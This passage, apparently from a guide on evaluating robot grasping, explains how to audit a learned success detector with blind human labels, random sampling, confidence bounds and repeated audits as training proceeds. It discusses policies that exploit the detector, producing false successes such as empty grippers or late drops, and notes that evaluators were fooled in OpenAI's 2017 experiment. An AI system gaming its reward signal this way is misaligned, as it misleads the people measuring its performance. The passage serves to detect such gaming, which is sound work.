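3. Have people label each one without seeing the detector's score, using extra evidence such as a side camera or the object itself.
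4. Count each kind of false success separately, such as empty grippers, wrong objects and late drops.
5. Repeat the audit as the policy changes.

The extra evidence matters because people watching the detector's own camera can make the same mistake as the detector, as the evaluators in OpenAI's 2017 experiment did. People also make ordinary labeling mistakes. If a person wrongly rejects 2% of real grasps, an audit of 100 reported successes will produce about two "false successes" even when the detector has made no errors. A second person can recheck these cases.

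Estimating the detector's error rate requires random sampling. The highest-scoring episodes are also worth inspecting because exploits are often concentrated there, but they don't represent the rest. Sampling only episodes on which two detectors disagree would miss every error that both make. A separate sample of reported failures can show how many successes the detector misses.

Finding no errors doesn't mean that there are none. If a share p of reported successes is false, the chance that a random sample of n contains no false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that is compatible with a clean sample of 100 at 95% confidence, set

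(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives p = 2.95%. A handy approximation is 3/n.

| Checks with no errors | False share could still be |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

These limits apply to the share of reported successes that are false, not to the false positive rate.

Even a small audit can detect a common error. In the dataset of Nakahara and colleagues, 8.7% of the program's reported successes were false. A random sample of 30 reported successes would have included no false ones about 7% of the time, and a sample of 100 almost never. Detecting a rare exploit takes many more labels.

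Counting each type of error separately matters because a stable total can hide a change. Suppose one audit of 100 reported successes finds 3 wrong objects and 12 late drops, and a later audit of 100 finds 12 wrong objects and 3 late drops. The detector's precision is 85% both times, but the policy has probably started to choose the wrong object more often. Small counts need careful interpretation, since 3 wrong objects in 100 is compatible with a true share of up to 7.6%, and a rise from 3 to 6 could easily be chance.

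### When an audit goes out of date

An audit measures how accurately one detector classifies the grasps of one policy. If an exploit accounts for 0.5% of reported successes and a laboratory checks 100 of them, there is a 61% chance that it finds no exploits. If each later stage of training then doubles the ratio of exploits to other reported successes, the exploit will make up 56% of reported successes after eight stages. The audit was accurate for the policy it tested, but training has since changed that policy. The check before training has the same limitation.

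How often to repeat an audit depends on how quickly the policy changes and how serious a failure would be. In a 40-round training run like those of Luo and colleagues, labelling 100 reported successes after every round would take 4,000 labels, almost as many as the 5,040 needed to label every episode. Auditing every tenth round would take 400. A single round of 126 episodes might not contain 100 reported successes, so the laboratory would sometimes have to run extra episodes with the policy held fixed.

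Training the detector on these labels can also improve it, much as a classifier can learn from the policy's own states during training. But the detector may then do unusually well on the labeled episodes and make new errors elsewhere, so the laboratory needs fresh episodes and labels to audit it.
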